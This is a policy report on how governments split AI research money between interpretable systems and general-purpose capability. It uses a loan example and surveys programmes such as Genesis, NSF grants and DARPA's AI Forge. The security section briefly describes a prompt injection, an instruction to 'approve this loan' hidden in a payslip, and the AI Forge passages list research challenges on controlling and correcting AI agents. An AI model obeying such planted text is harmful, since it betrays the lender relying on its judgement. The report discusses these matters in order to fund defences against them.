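# Interpretable AI or general-purpose capability: what should public research money fund?

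## What the choice is between

Governments pay for part of the world's research on artificial intelligence (AI). One long-running disagreement is over how much of this money should go to AI that people can understand and how much to AI that can do more things. People on every side use the words "interpretable", "explainable" and "general", but often mean different things by them.

The U.S. Code (2024) defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, in pursuit of objectives set by people. Some of these systems follow rules that a person wrote. Most of the prominent recent ones are neural networks, which are layers of simple connected units. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections (the "weights") over many examples until the network produces the right outputs. Nobody writes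 the resulting rules. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

### One loan, decided three ways

Suppose a homeowner asks a bank for a credit line. The US credit-scoring company FICO has made public 10,459 anonymised applications for home-equity credit, each with 23 facts about the customer. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) describes the task for this data as predicting whether the customer was ever more than 90 days overdue within 24 months.

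The first bank uses a scorecard with five lines. The points here are invented, but real scorecards have this form.

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| A payment over 60 days late in the past two years | 3 |
| Credit cards drawn to more than 75% of their limit | 2 |
| Four or more credit applications in the past six months | 2 |
| Oldest account opened less than three years ago | 1 |
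| Mortgage paid on time for at least five years | −2 |

The bank refuses anyone with 5 points or more. An applicant with a late payment, full credit cards and no old accounts has 6 points, so the bank refuses her. She can check the sum and see that paying down the cards would bring her to 4, and that she should have had 3 if the late payment is a clerical error. This system is *interpretable by design*, which means a person can follow its workings directly. Short lists of if-then rules are also interpretable by design, and so are logic programs, in which a computer derives its answer from explicit logical statements.

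Interpretability has no exact threshold. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that it differs from field to field and has no single definition, though an interpretable model usually has some constraint on its form. For data in tables, a useful constraint is brevity, since people can handle only about seven items at once. A scorecard with three hundred lines would use the same arithmetic as one with five, but hardly anyone could follow it. Even the five-line version shows the applicant only how the bank reached its decision, not why people default.

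The second bank feeds the same facts into an opaque model, perhaps a neural network. Rudin separates two reasons for calling a model a "black box": the function may be too complicated for anyone to comprehend, or its owner may keep it secret. (For the second reason, even our scorecard would be a black box if a vendor hid the points.) After the model produces its output, the bank runs a separate method to give the applicant a reason. This method returns a list of important features, say late payments, card use and age of accounts, in that order. Such an account is called a *post-hoc explanation*. Lists of this kind are called feature attributions, and the review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that they are by far the most common approach.

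The applicant can do less with the list than with the scorecard, because the list does not tell her how the features combine or how far she would have to pay down her cards. It may also be wrong about the model. Rudin argues that if an explanation matched the original model perfectly, the bank could use the explanation instead, so any explanation worth having separately must be wrong somewhere. An explanatory model can even reproduce the original's outputs while relying on different facts. Rudin's example is a program that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in her data, so a second model could imitate the predictions using race, and a reader would falsely conclude that the first model used it. The argument applies most strongly to simplified replicas of a model. A bare list of features is a weaker claim, and its usual fault is that it leaves out too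 much.

The third bank gives the whole file, including letters and payslips, to a large language model, a neural network trained on a great deal of text. The model returns a refusal and a fluent paragraph of reasons. Those reasons are also generated output and may not match the computation behind the refusal, so they too are a post-hoc explanation.

Researchers can instead examine the network's internal activity. They might record it on thousands of loan files, some with missed payments and some without, and train a *probe*, a small classifier that tries to tell the two groups apart from that activity alone. If the probe succeeds, information about missed payments is present at that point in the network. But the refusal may not depend on that information, since Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations and may miss the causes. To test whether it does, the researchers run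 the file again while removing the missed-payment signal from the activity. If the refusal turns into an approval, they have evidence that the signal was a cause.

This is *mechanistic interpretability*, research that tries to work out which internal parts of a trained network cause its behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues describe its main method as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. The mechanisms can be unlike anything a person would design. Researchers who took apart a small network that had learned a simple form of addition found that it used Fourier transforms, a technique for breaking signals into waves. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it.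 One successful probe on loan files falls far short of enabling such predictions.

The labels are less stable than this suggests. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability", and its first explicit definition, from 2021, compared the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. According to *Mechanistic?* (2024), many researchers have since stretched the term to cover any inspection of a model's internals, whether or not it tests causes. *Explainable AI* (XAI) is an older umbrella term, which the US defence research agency DARPA used from 2017 for both interpretable models and post-hoc explanations. A 2021 draft from the US standards institute, NIST, calls a system explainable if people can easily understand its operations and interpretable if its output helps them make a meaningful decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,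 2026) uses "interpretability" to mean understanding a model's inner workings. Two grants with the same word in the title may therefore pay for quite different research.

*Neuro-symbolic AI* is a hybrid approach that joins neural networks to explicit symbols, rules or logic. A fourth bank could use a network to extract the figures from the payslips and the five-line scorecard to make the decision. The applicant could then follow how the scorecard was applied, but not how the network extracted the figures.

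### Doing more things

The scorecard handles only loans, which makes it *narrow* AI. The language model could also draft the refusal letter, translate it and write some of the bank's software. *General-purpose AI* is a system that handles many kinds of task without a developer building it for each, and a *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Generality and interpretability are separate properties, since the probing in the third bank is an attempt to understand a general-purpose model.

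*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a further step, and its meaning is disputed. Bengio and colleagues define it as a hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) calls the term "frustratingly nebulous". It proposes a standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and a score from 0% to 100% based on the tests psychologists give to people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that definition and several others, arguing that human cognition is not general. Congress has meanwhile put the term into law. The 2026 defence act, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), sets up a Pentagon committee to prepare for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The section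 defines other terms but not AGI. Without an agreed definition, an agency that funded "progress towards AGI" would have trouble showing what its money had achieved.

### Reliability, security and assurance

Advocates of both kinds of research promise systems that people can depend on. *Reliability* is how consistently a system does what it is meant to do, including under conditions it was not trained on. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering to break it into four parts: consistency over repeated runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning a limit on the harm a failure does. Their measure of consistent outcomes gives a system that fails every run the same perfect score as one that succeeds every run. If $p$ is the share of repeated runs on a task that succeed,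 the task scores $(2p - 1)^2$, and the system's score is the average over all its tasks.

If the language model judges the same loan file ten times and gives the correct decision five times, the file scores 0. It scores 0.64 if the model is correct nine times, and 1 if it is correct all ten times. A model that is wrong all ten times also scores 1. The scorecard always scores 1 because the same facts always give the same sum, but this is no evidence that its points are well chosen.

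Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their study. Those belong to *security*, which covers how well a system withstands attack and how well it is kept from harming other systems. An applicant who hides the instruction "approve this loan" in a payslip is testing how well the system withstands attack. Preventing harm to other systems matters once a model can act on other computers. For instance, the voluntary commitments that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 include controls to stop models from hacking into systems.

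*Assurance* is the evidence that justifies relying on a system for a stated purpose. It can come from any method, including understanding the system's mechanism and testing the system. Developers sometimes assemble this evidence into a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the guide to a research programme for universities, lists interpretability alongside monitoring and containment as parts of a single assurance case. So someone can want much more assurance and still be unsure that interpretability is the best way to get it.

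### Three trade-offs

The claim that interpretability and capability compete can mean at least three things, and the debate tends to run them together.

Within a model, the issue is whether making it interpretable reduces its accuracy. FICO held a contest on its loan data in 2018, and *AI Explainability 360* (2021) reports that a directly interpretable model reached 72% accuracy, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), by another team, reports no loss of accuracy, and adds that the vast majority of entrants still built black boxes and then explained them. Rudin calls the idea of a *necessary* trade-off a myth. We can't infer much about language models from any of this.

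Within a budget, the issue is whether a grant for one kind of research displaces the other. That depends on what is scarce, such as money, computing time or trained people. It also depends on *additionality*, the research that happens only because of public money. If companies would have done a piece of capability research anyway, a public grant for it adds little. By contrast, DARPA claims that industry underfunds interpretability research for national security because it has no immediate commercial payoff. That may well be right, but DARPA is making the case for its own programme.

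The third trade-off is about which kind of research must come first. One view is that people should understand today's systems before anyone builds stronger ones. Another is that researchers need capable systems before there is much worth explaining. The history in Sharkey and colleagues gives the second view some support, since mechanistic work developed in response to models such as GPT-3, an early large language model, but it does not show that the field had to develop in this order.

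A person can accept any one of these and deny the other two. A bank regulator may accept the trade-off within a model because she believes that scorecards miss some defaulters whom an opaque model would catch. She can still think that a university group working on scorecards takes nothing from a company training language models with its investors' money, and that the two can work at the same time. A member of a grant panel might agree with Rudin that interpretable models lose no accuracy and see no reason for either kind of research to wait, but still have to choose between two good applications for the one remaining award. Someone who considers both accuracy and money irrelevant can care only about the order, and insist that no general-purpose model be used in lending until researchers can identify what drives its refusals. The argument that interpretable models are less accurate, so funding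 them slows progress, is therefore missing a step, and so is the reverse argument that they are just as accurate and should have the money.

### What a government can do with its money

The familiar way to fund research is the grant, which pays researchers, usually at universities, for a project they propose. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) makes such grants and also supports standing AI research institutes. In a challenge programme, the funding agency instead chooses the problems and invites teams to solve them. AI Forge, which DARPA runs with NSF and a centre at NIST, has five challenges under interpretability alone, including how to trace a failure that appears only after a long series of steps.

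Shared computing programmes, such as NSF's National AI Research Resource pilot, give researchers access to machines they could not afford themselves. AI Forge also includes access to frontier-scale computing and models. National laboratories employ their own scientists and run their own large computers. In the United States, many of these laboratories belong to the Department of Energy, which has an AI research programme established by law.

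A government can also influence AI development as a customer. The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to draw up a framework for the AI it develops and buys, with standards for performance, testing and security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. A buyer who will not accept an unexplained refusal gives vendors a reason to work on explanation, and that spending need not appear in a research budget.

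### "Super intelligence"

The American programmes now use a different name for AI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" on websites, in reports and in other non-statutory documents. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* carries the full text. The preamble describes capabilities far beyond what the old name suggested, but the operative clause gives the new term the existing U.S. Code definition of AI, so the term is not limited to very powerful systems. NSF's *Super Intelligence* page states that the agency has invested in super intelligence research since the early 1960s, although researchers ordinarily keep that word for hypothetical systems far beyond human ability.

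The definition may still change. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new one, but only Congress can enact it, as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains. After the November midterm elections, Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory; neither the commission nor the White House immediately gave details, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). Existing statutes and the research literature still use "AI", and so does this report.

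## How governments divide their AI research money

Governments rarely say how much they spend on interpretability. They report research spending by agency and by programme, and one budget line may cover explanation methods, new chips and crop forecasts. Any figure for the split between interpretable AI and general-purpose capability is therefore an estimate based on someone's reading of the programme descriptions, and two careful readers could reach quite different totals. In the United States, the largest programmes are also the hardest to classify.

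### The Genesis Mission

The largest American sum goes to the Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up scientific research with AI. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 at the Department of Energy, and more than 15 agencies now contribute. In July 2026 the administration announced over $5 billion in commitments. According to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), the agencies will provide research awards, new calls for proposals, scientific datasets and research facilities. The Department of Energy also supplies a shared platform that connects researchers with data, computers and AI tools.

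The announcement describes 18 challenges. NASA and the Department of Energy will use AI to search more than 150 petabytes of data from telescopes and spacecraft. The Department of Veterans Affairs will train models on health records and genetic data to detect disease earlier. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, will work with the nuclear weapons agency to design and certify weapon parts faster. None of the 18 challenges is meant to find out how an AI system works.

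Still, not all of the $5 billion is for general-purpose AI. A model used to look for the causes of childhood cancers is narrow, even if it needs a supercomputer. *5 projects at UW–Madison aimed at transforming science and energy with AI* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026) describes a broader project, an award that will pay physicists to study how large models can learn from several areas of physics at once. Other parts of Genesis call for "physics-informed" models, which have known physical laws built into them and could, on a generous reading, count as a step towards systems that are interpretable by design. But Genesis mostly pays scientists to use AI, which neither side of the interpretability debate was asking for.

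The $5 billion is also hard to trace. The University of Florida's *Department of Energy Genesis Mission grant to UF-led team* (2026) reports that the Department of Energy chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. Skinner (2026), writing for the innovation-policy group SSTI, describes these awards as "sharing up to $5 billion", or an average of up to $18 million each. Skinner seems to have confused the department's total with the government-wide one. The department's call for proposals was for $293 million, and the five awards at the University of Wisconsin–Madison are worth $500,000 to $750,000 each for nine months of work. At that size, all 278 awards would total $139 million to $209 million.

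Skinner's account of the other agencies is more useful:

- NSF will spend $400 million over four years on 20 "programmable cloud laboratories", $83 million on data centres for research and related planning grants, and $100 million on datasets for AI.
- The Pentagon expects to commit over $200 million in the 2026 budget year and over $1.3 billion in 2027. Part of this is for a biosecurity computing project, which would grow from $30 million to $150 million.

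With the Department of Energy's call, these sums come to about $2.4 billion. Even if all of that counts towards the $5 billion, more than half of the total is unexplained. Some of the rest may be in the health agencies, whose contribution Skinner describes without giving a figure.

In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced over $320 million to begin building the platform and to develop its AI capabilities (*Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*, 2025). But the president's budget request for 2027 has no funding for the American Science Cloud, which the department calls the "cornerstone" of the platform's infrastructure (APS News, 2026).

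### A larger share of a smaller budget

On the day of the $5 billion announcement, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a congressional committee that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. He also said that the Genesis money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, as Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. So at least some of it is money that those agencies would have spent on something else.

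The largest proposed cut is at NSF. The administration requested $4.0 billion for 2027, $4.8 billion less than Congress gave the agency for 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Congress may not follow this request. The administration also tried to halve NSF's budget for 2026, but Congress refused and provided $8.75 billion, a cut of 3%, according to the university association AAU.

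Scientists may turn to AI funding when other programmes end. Farren Isaacs, a synthetic biologist at Yale, learned in January that a federal programme whose grant he hoped to renew was ending. His laboratory was already developing AI for designing genomes, so he applied to Genesis and won an award (Riddle, 2026, *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*). Awards like his raise the government's AI total but may not increase the amount of research. Patrick McCray, a historian whom Riddle interviewed, considers the Genesis research worthwhile but notes that its vision leaves out much of the social sciences. A social science laboratory could not have switched to Genesis funding as easily.

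The White House budget office has proposed a rule that would let political appointees pick research proposals in place of peer reviewers. Kovac reports that thousands of scientists have objected, while Kratsios said that NSF awards would still depend on merit. If the rule takes effect, the balance between kinds of AI research could follow an administration's priorities more closely than it does now.

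### What NSF pays for

NSF says on its website that it invests over $700 million a year in AI. NSF's *AI Impacts* estimates that the agency provides roughly a quarter of federal support for AI research at American universities. Its budget papers also mention interpretability. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, part of NSF's request for 2026, lists "explainability and robustness of AI-based decision-making" among the topics the agency will support, along with computer vision, robotics, new semiconductors, cybersecurity and software engineering. The list does not give a funding amount for any of these topics.

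What the request does give is a breakdown by directorate, the main divisions of the agency.

| NSF directorate | 2024 plan ($ million) | 2026 request ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 342.18 | 284.54 |
| Engineering | 77.80 | 83.19 |
| Mathematics and physical sciences | 73.07 | 90.07 |
| Technology and partnerships | 72.23 | 72.23 |
| Education | 35.00 | 35.00 |
| Biology | 20.00 | 50.00 |
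| Social and behavioural sciences | 12.42 | 15.00 |
| Geosciences, including polar programmes | 1.95 | 24.20 |
| Integrative activities | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Total** | **635.65** | **655.23** |

The total rises by 3%, but computing falls by 17%, while biology more than doubles and the geosciences go from almost nothing to $24 million. Computing is where one would expect to find most research on AI itself, whether the aim is to explain it or to extend it. The plan therefore leans the same way as Genesis, towards the use of AI in other sciences. (These figures are also a request, and NSF warns that they may overlap with its spending on other topics. That may be part of the reason why they do not match the $700 million on its website.)

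Some programmes, such as NSF's National AI Research Institutes, are hard to classify as funding either interpretability or general capability. In 2025 the agency announced $100 million for a group of these institutes, in partnership with private funders, and listed their fields as mental health, materials discovery, science education, human–AI collaboration and drug development. A team working on AI for mental health might spend one year making a model's advice understandable to a therapist and the next making the advice better, but the award would look the same in both years.

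The National Deep Inference Fabric is at the other extreme. NSF funded this project at Northeastern University with $9 million in 2024. Large language models need more computing hardware than most university groups have, and commercial services let researchers send questions and read replies but not look inside the model. The Fabric runs large open models on shared machines and lets researchers record or change the models' internal activity remotely. A researcher could use it to run the missed-payment experiment on the third bank's model. All of the $9 million is for understanding general-purpose models, and it is little more than 1% of what NSF says it spends on AI in a single year.

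### DARPA and AI Forge

DARPA's best-known effort in this field, the Explainable AI programme, ran from 2017 to 2021. In 2018, the agency announced that it would invest more than $2 billion in AI through a campaign called AI Next. The campaign covered both work on explanation and robustness and work on improving machines' reasoning, so the total does not measure DARPA's spending on either.

The current programme, AI Forge, has a clear political mandate. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, recommended a DARPA-led technology programme to advance AI interpretability, control (techniques that make a system carry out what people intend) and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack). DARPA and NSF developed the programme with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In January 2026 they brought eight leading AI companies together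 with the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies to agree on the problems. University researchers will do the work, mostly for military customers. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the programme's website, lists 13 government sponsors, including the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and Cyber Command.

The result was a list of 15 research challenges, which DARPA published in June 2026. In shortened form they are:

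| Interpretability | Control | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Find the internal causes of a model's behaviour and use them to predict failures | Build models that know when they are uncertain and ask for guidance | Withstand corrupted training data |
| Trace failures that appear only after many steps, without access to the model's internals | Record where each part of an AI system came from | Defend against attackers who probe a system and adapt |
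| Produce explanations automatically and verify them | Confine AI agents to permitted actions and information | Keep a group of agents working after an attacker has subverted some of them |
| Trace how an agent sets goals, plans and uses tools | Correct an agent while it is running | Protect systems that keep learning from new data |
| Evaluate scientific results from AI that surpasses human experts | Design tests that predict performance in real use | Agree on credible measures of robustness |

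The interpretability column is broader than its title suggests. Only the first challenge, which is to find the internal mechanisms that cause a decision and predict how they will behave under stress, is squarely mechanistic interpretability. The second has to be solved without any view of the internals. The fifth is about checking an AI system's proofs and experiments, and a team could make good progress on it without learning anything about how the system produced them. No challenge in the column is about building systems that are interpretable by design, so researchers who work on scorecards or short rule lists would find it hard to see where they fit, even though the programme's first heading is "interpretability".

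DARPA planned from the start to revise its list of challenges every six months, and has already done so. The second version, in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, has nine challenges in four areas, including a new one, AI assurance. Interpretability now has two challenges: to predict emerging failures early enough to act, and to establish what caused a failure and how to correct it. The problem of verifying science that exceeds human expertise has moved to assurance. Interpretability's share of the challenges has fallen from a third to two in nine, but part of that drop is relabelling, since the challenge that moved had little to do with understanding how a system works. Control has also gained a problem that was less prominent before, which is how to keep authority over AI that does research and development by itself.

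#### How a university wins an award

A nonprofit, Riverside Research, runs the competition. It sends the call for proposals to universities that have joined the AI Forge forum. Each university may submit one abstract of up to five pages, on a single challenge. A governing council selects some of the teams to present their ideas at a Pitch Day, and then chooses the winners. Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. Each team has 12 months to do the work and then demonstrates its results to the council.

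Each university may submit only one abstract, so a university with strong groups in both interpretability and security has to choose which to put forward in that round. The share of money that interpretability receives therefore depends first on these choices and then on what the council prefers.

The lead researcher must also be a US citizen or permanent resident and spend at least 20% of their time on the project. National laboratories cannot take part. Teams are to release their results under permissive open-source licences, so other researchers, including those at the AI companies, should be able to use them.

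In June, DARPA sent universities a request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), which gives an award range of "$750K to $3M or higher" for up to one year, with several awards in each year of the programme. GovSignals reports a lower cap of $1.5 million for the first round, including salaries and the university's overheads. Computing is funded separately, with no fixed limit. A year is short for a problem such as the first interpretability challenge, which DARPA says aims at a "broadly applicable causal science of model behavior". New calls should follow about every six months, and a successful team may be able to continue under a later one.

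The only total for the whole programme is in a Pentagon press release reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy*. It lists "AI Forge ($40 million)" without a time period or a funding agency. At the first round's cap per project, $40 million would fund 26 projects if none of it went to administration or computing. Demand is well above that, since DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information, with each university limited to one. GovSignals counts 129 participating institutions on the programme's website and, so far, no active projects or published results.

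### Money for testing

Some federal money related to reliability and security pays for testing rather than explanation or capability, and the administration wants to spend more on it. The House Science Committee reports that the administration's 2027 request would raise NIST's spending on AI measurement and standards from $56 million to $73 million, while cutting its funding for quantum science and biotechnology. NIST's total budget would fall from $1,847 million in 2026 to $854 million, but about $663 million of the 2026 figure was for one-off projects that Congress had added. Without those projects, the cut is about 28%.

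Nearly all of the increase is for CAISI, whose budget would reach $27 million. About $11 million of the new money would fund the centre's evaluations of American and foreign AI systems, covering their abilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. Another $5 million would go to research on frontier models and the publication of evaluations. Evaluators can do much of this work without knowing how a model works, so it is spending on assurance, and counting it as interpretability funding would overstate that total.

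### Other governments

China's main state funder of basic research, the National Natural Science Foundation, runs a major research plan on explainable and generalisable methods for the next generation of AI, with both aims in the title. Systems built with deep learning, the training of large neural networks, are hard to explain, break easily and need a great deal of data. The foundation wants new methods that reduce all of these faults and also apply across many fields. The plan's budget cannot be divided between interpretability and general capability, because the same project is supposed to serve both.

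The Chinese state supports its AI industry on a much larger scale. In January 2025 state-backed investors set up a national AI fund with 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion. But the fund takes stakes in companies, so it is not comparable with a research grant, and it also covers more than large models.

In the United Kingdom, much of the relevant money is for safety. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs high-risk research, set aside £59 million for a programme called Safeguarded AI. The original plan was to pair a powerful AI system with a mathematical model of the setting in which it would act. Other software would then check a proof that the system's proposed actions stay within agreed limits. The system could remain opaque as long as people could trust the model and the proof, so the programme is hard to classify as funding for either interpretability or general-purpose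 capability. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from public and private partners. The project funds research on how to make AI systems act as people intend, including work on interpretability. The government has also committed £60 million to AI laboratories at Oxford and University College London in 2026.

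The European Union has funded both kinds of work separately. The European Research Council gave an advanced grant, normally capped at €2.5 million, to a University of Pisa project on explaining the decisions of AI systems. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium that began in 2025, builds open language models for European languages. The EU's Digital Europe programme supplies €20.6 million of its €37.4 million budget. These two projects illustrate a difference in cost, though not how the EU divides its whole budget. An explanation project can consist of a few researchers and ordinary computers, whereas a project that trains a large language model also has to pay for the training run.

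South Korea has also supported both interpretable AI and general-purpose capability. Its science ministry has supported a research centre for explainable AI, now at the university KAIST. In August 2025 the government chose five teams, most of them led by large companies, to compete to build national general-purpose models. It gives the teams access to processors and data, and it planned to drop the weaker ones in stages.

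### Sorting the programmes

The table brings together the main programmes. Its last column is a judgement about what each one mostly pays for.

| Programme | Sum and date | What it buys | Closest kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA Explainable AI (US) | 2017–2021 | Interpretable models and explanations for users | Understanding |
| DARPA AI Next (US) | Over $2 billion, announced 2018 | Research across AI | Cannot be sorted |
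| NSF's AI spending (US) | Over $700 million a year | Grants, institutes, education, computing | Cannot be sorted |
| National AI Research Institutes (US) | $100 million, 2025 | University-led centres, most with an applied theme | Cannot be sorted |
| National Deep Inference Fabric (US) | $9 million, 2024 | Access to the internals of large models | Understanding |
| AI Forge (US) | $40 million, period not stated | 12-month university projects | Understanding, control and security |
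| Genesis Mission (US) | Over $5 billion, announced 2026 | AI for scientific research | Use of AI |
| CAISI (US) | $27 million, requested for 2027 | Tests of advanced models | Testing |
| Explainable and generalisable AI plan (China) | Current | Basic research on new AI methods | Both at once |
| National AI fund (China) | 60 billion yuan, 2025 | Stakes in AI companies | Mostly capability |
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59 million | Mathematical guarantees of safety | Assurance |
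| Alignment Project (UK) | £15 million at launch, 2025 | Research grants on alignment | Mostly assurance |
| OpenEuroLLM (EU) | €37.4 million, 2025 | Open language models | Capability |
| National model competition (South Korea) | From 2025 | General-purpose models | Capability |

These sums cannot be meaningfully added together, because some cover one year and others several, and they mix grants with investments and with requests that a legislature may refuse. The programmes devoted wholly to understanding AI are small, however. As a rough illustration, if a third of AI Forge's $40 million goes to interpretability, that share and the National Deep Inference Fabric together come to about $22 million, less than half of 1% of the Genesis commitments.

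The $22 million figure would be a poor estimate of what the United States spends on interpretability, because it leaves out every ordinary grant. If only 5% of NSF's yearly AI spending went to explainable or interpretable methods, that alone would be $35 million a year. At 1% it would be $7 million. NSF's budget papers do not show which share is closer, and the same uncertainty applies to DARPA's $2 billion. Any precise share quoted for interpretability is therefore mostly a guess about these unsorted grants. A better figure would require reading and classifying the abstracts of several thousand awards, with a rule for the many that mention both explanation and accuracy.

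## The case for funding systems that are interpretable by design

None of the AI Forge challenges asks for a system that is interpretable by design. Some researchers think the field has this backwards and should build systems that people can follow from the start, instead of looking for ways to explain opaque ones. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes this case for high-stakes decisions such as bail, parole and medical diagnosis. In outline, Rudin argues:

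1. A post-hoc explanation cannot be fully faithful to the model it explains.
2. People who make or face high-stakes decisions need a faithful account of them.
3. An interpretable model often predicts as well as an opaque one.
4. So nobody should use an opaque model for such a decision where an interpretable one will serve.

### Why explanations are not enough

If, as Rudin argues, a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, the reader cannot tell where. When an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, a judge cannot know whether the case in front of her is among the other 10%. Some explanations also give too little information to be much use. Image classifiers often come with a map that highlights the parts of a picture the network relied on. In one of Rudin's examples, a photograph of a dog produces almost the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

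This establishes that explanations are imperfect but doesn't show how often they fail. A method that failed once in 100,000 cases might be good enough for a court, so whether explanations are reliable enough to use depends largely on error rates that researchers have to measure.

Her main high-stakes example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use for bail and parole. It takes more than 130 inputs. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error ($1 - 0.99^{130}$). A defendant who cannot see the calculation will struggle to find the error. COMPAS also does not account for how serious the current charge is, and a judge who does not know this cannot correct for it.

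But COMPAS is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, it would be interpretable if the company published it. Courts could solve that problem without new research by refusing to buy secret models. She also describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to respond to the word "portable" on the image, which describes the X-ray machine and not the patient. Rudin accepts that a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this too. Her examples therefore make a strong case against using models that nobody has examined, but a weaker one for interpretability by design.

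The rest of the argument depends on the claim that interpretable models can be as accurate as opaque ones. Rudin compares COMPAS with a machine-learned list of three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

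Rudin has a hypothesis about why such simple models exist. Many models of quite different forms usually fit a finite dataset about equally well. She calls this collection the *Rashomon set*, and argues that a large and varied set probably contains at least one model simple enough to follow. Her strongest claims are limited to data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests.

### Why this would need public money

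The case for using interpretable models is also a case for funding research on them only if good ones are scarce and the market will not supply them. Rudin thinks both are true. A company can charge for every prediction from a secret model, but it would struggle to charge for three published rules that anyone can copy. Researchers also mostly train in deep learning, so many organisations have nobody who could build an interpretable model.

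Finding a good short model is also a hard computing problem. For rule lists and decision trees, Rudin poses it as a search for the model $f$ that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases } f \text{ gets wrong} + \lambda \times \text{size of } f$$

where the size might be the number of rules. The value of $\lambda$ sets the price of complexity. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the search adds a rule only if that rule removes at least one percentage point of error. Checking every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, even for a fairly small dataset. CORELS, the algorithm that produced the three rules, uses mathematical proofs to discard most of the candidates without examining them, and it finished the Florida problem in under a minute.

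Larger problems need better algorithms, and some kinds of data need a new idea of what interpretable means. Her group has built a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with stored examples, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary network it started from. (The network learns for itself what counts as similar, so a person can see which parts matched but not entirely why.)

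Rudin suggests paying the developer of an interpretable model a lump sum and then releasing the model to the public. She also proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well, or, as a weaker rule, requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Either rule would create demand for interpretable models at little cost to a research budget. She warns, however, that the ban could drive companies away from useful work if governments applied it too broadly.

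A funder persuaded by these arguments would pay for better scorecards, rule lists and interpretable image models for courts and hospitals. Rudin's argument is little help in deciding whether to fund a language model that writes software, because nobody has a short list of rules that can replace one.

### Carchidi and the three waves

In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The policy analyst Vincent Carchidi argues in *American AI Leadership Should Not Be Defined By Machine Learning* (New Lines Institute, 2025) that the government should fund neuro-symbolic AI instead.

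He takes his history of the field from DARPA. John Launchbury, who ran its information office, divided AI into three waves in a talk (DARPA, 2017). The dates below come from DARPA slides (2018).

| Wave | Dates | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted knowledge | 1960s–1980s | Reasoning about a narrow problem | Cannot learn, and perceives the world poorly |
| Statistical learning | 1990s onwards | Perceiving and learning | Reasons poorly, and needs a great deal of data |
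| Contextual adaptation | Emerging | Meant to perceive, learn, reason and explain | Mostly unbuilt |

Tax software is a product of the first wave. Experts wrote the tax code out as rules, and the program applies them. Launchbury illustrated the change to statistical learning with DARPA's races for self-driving cars. In 2004 no car got further than eight miles along a 150-mile desert course, partly because the cars could not tell a shadow from a rock. A year later five cars finished, which he credits to machine learning.

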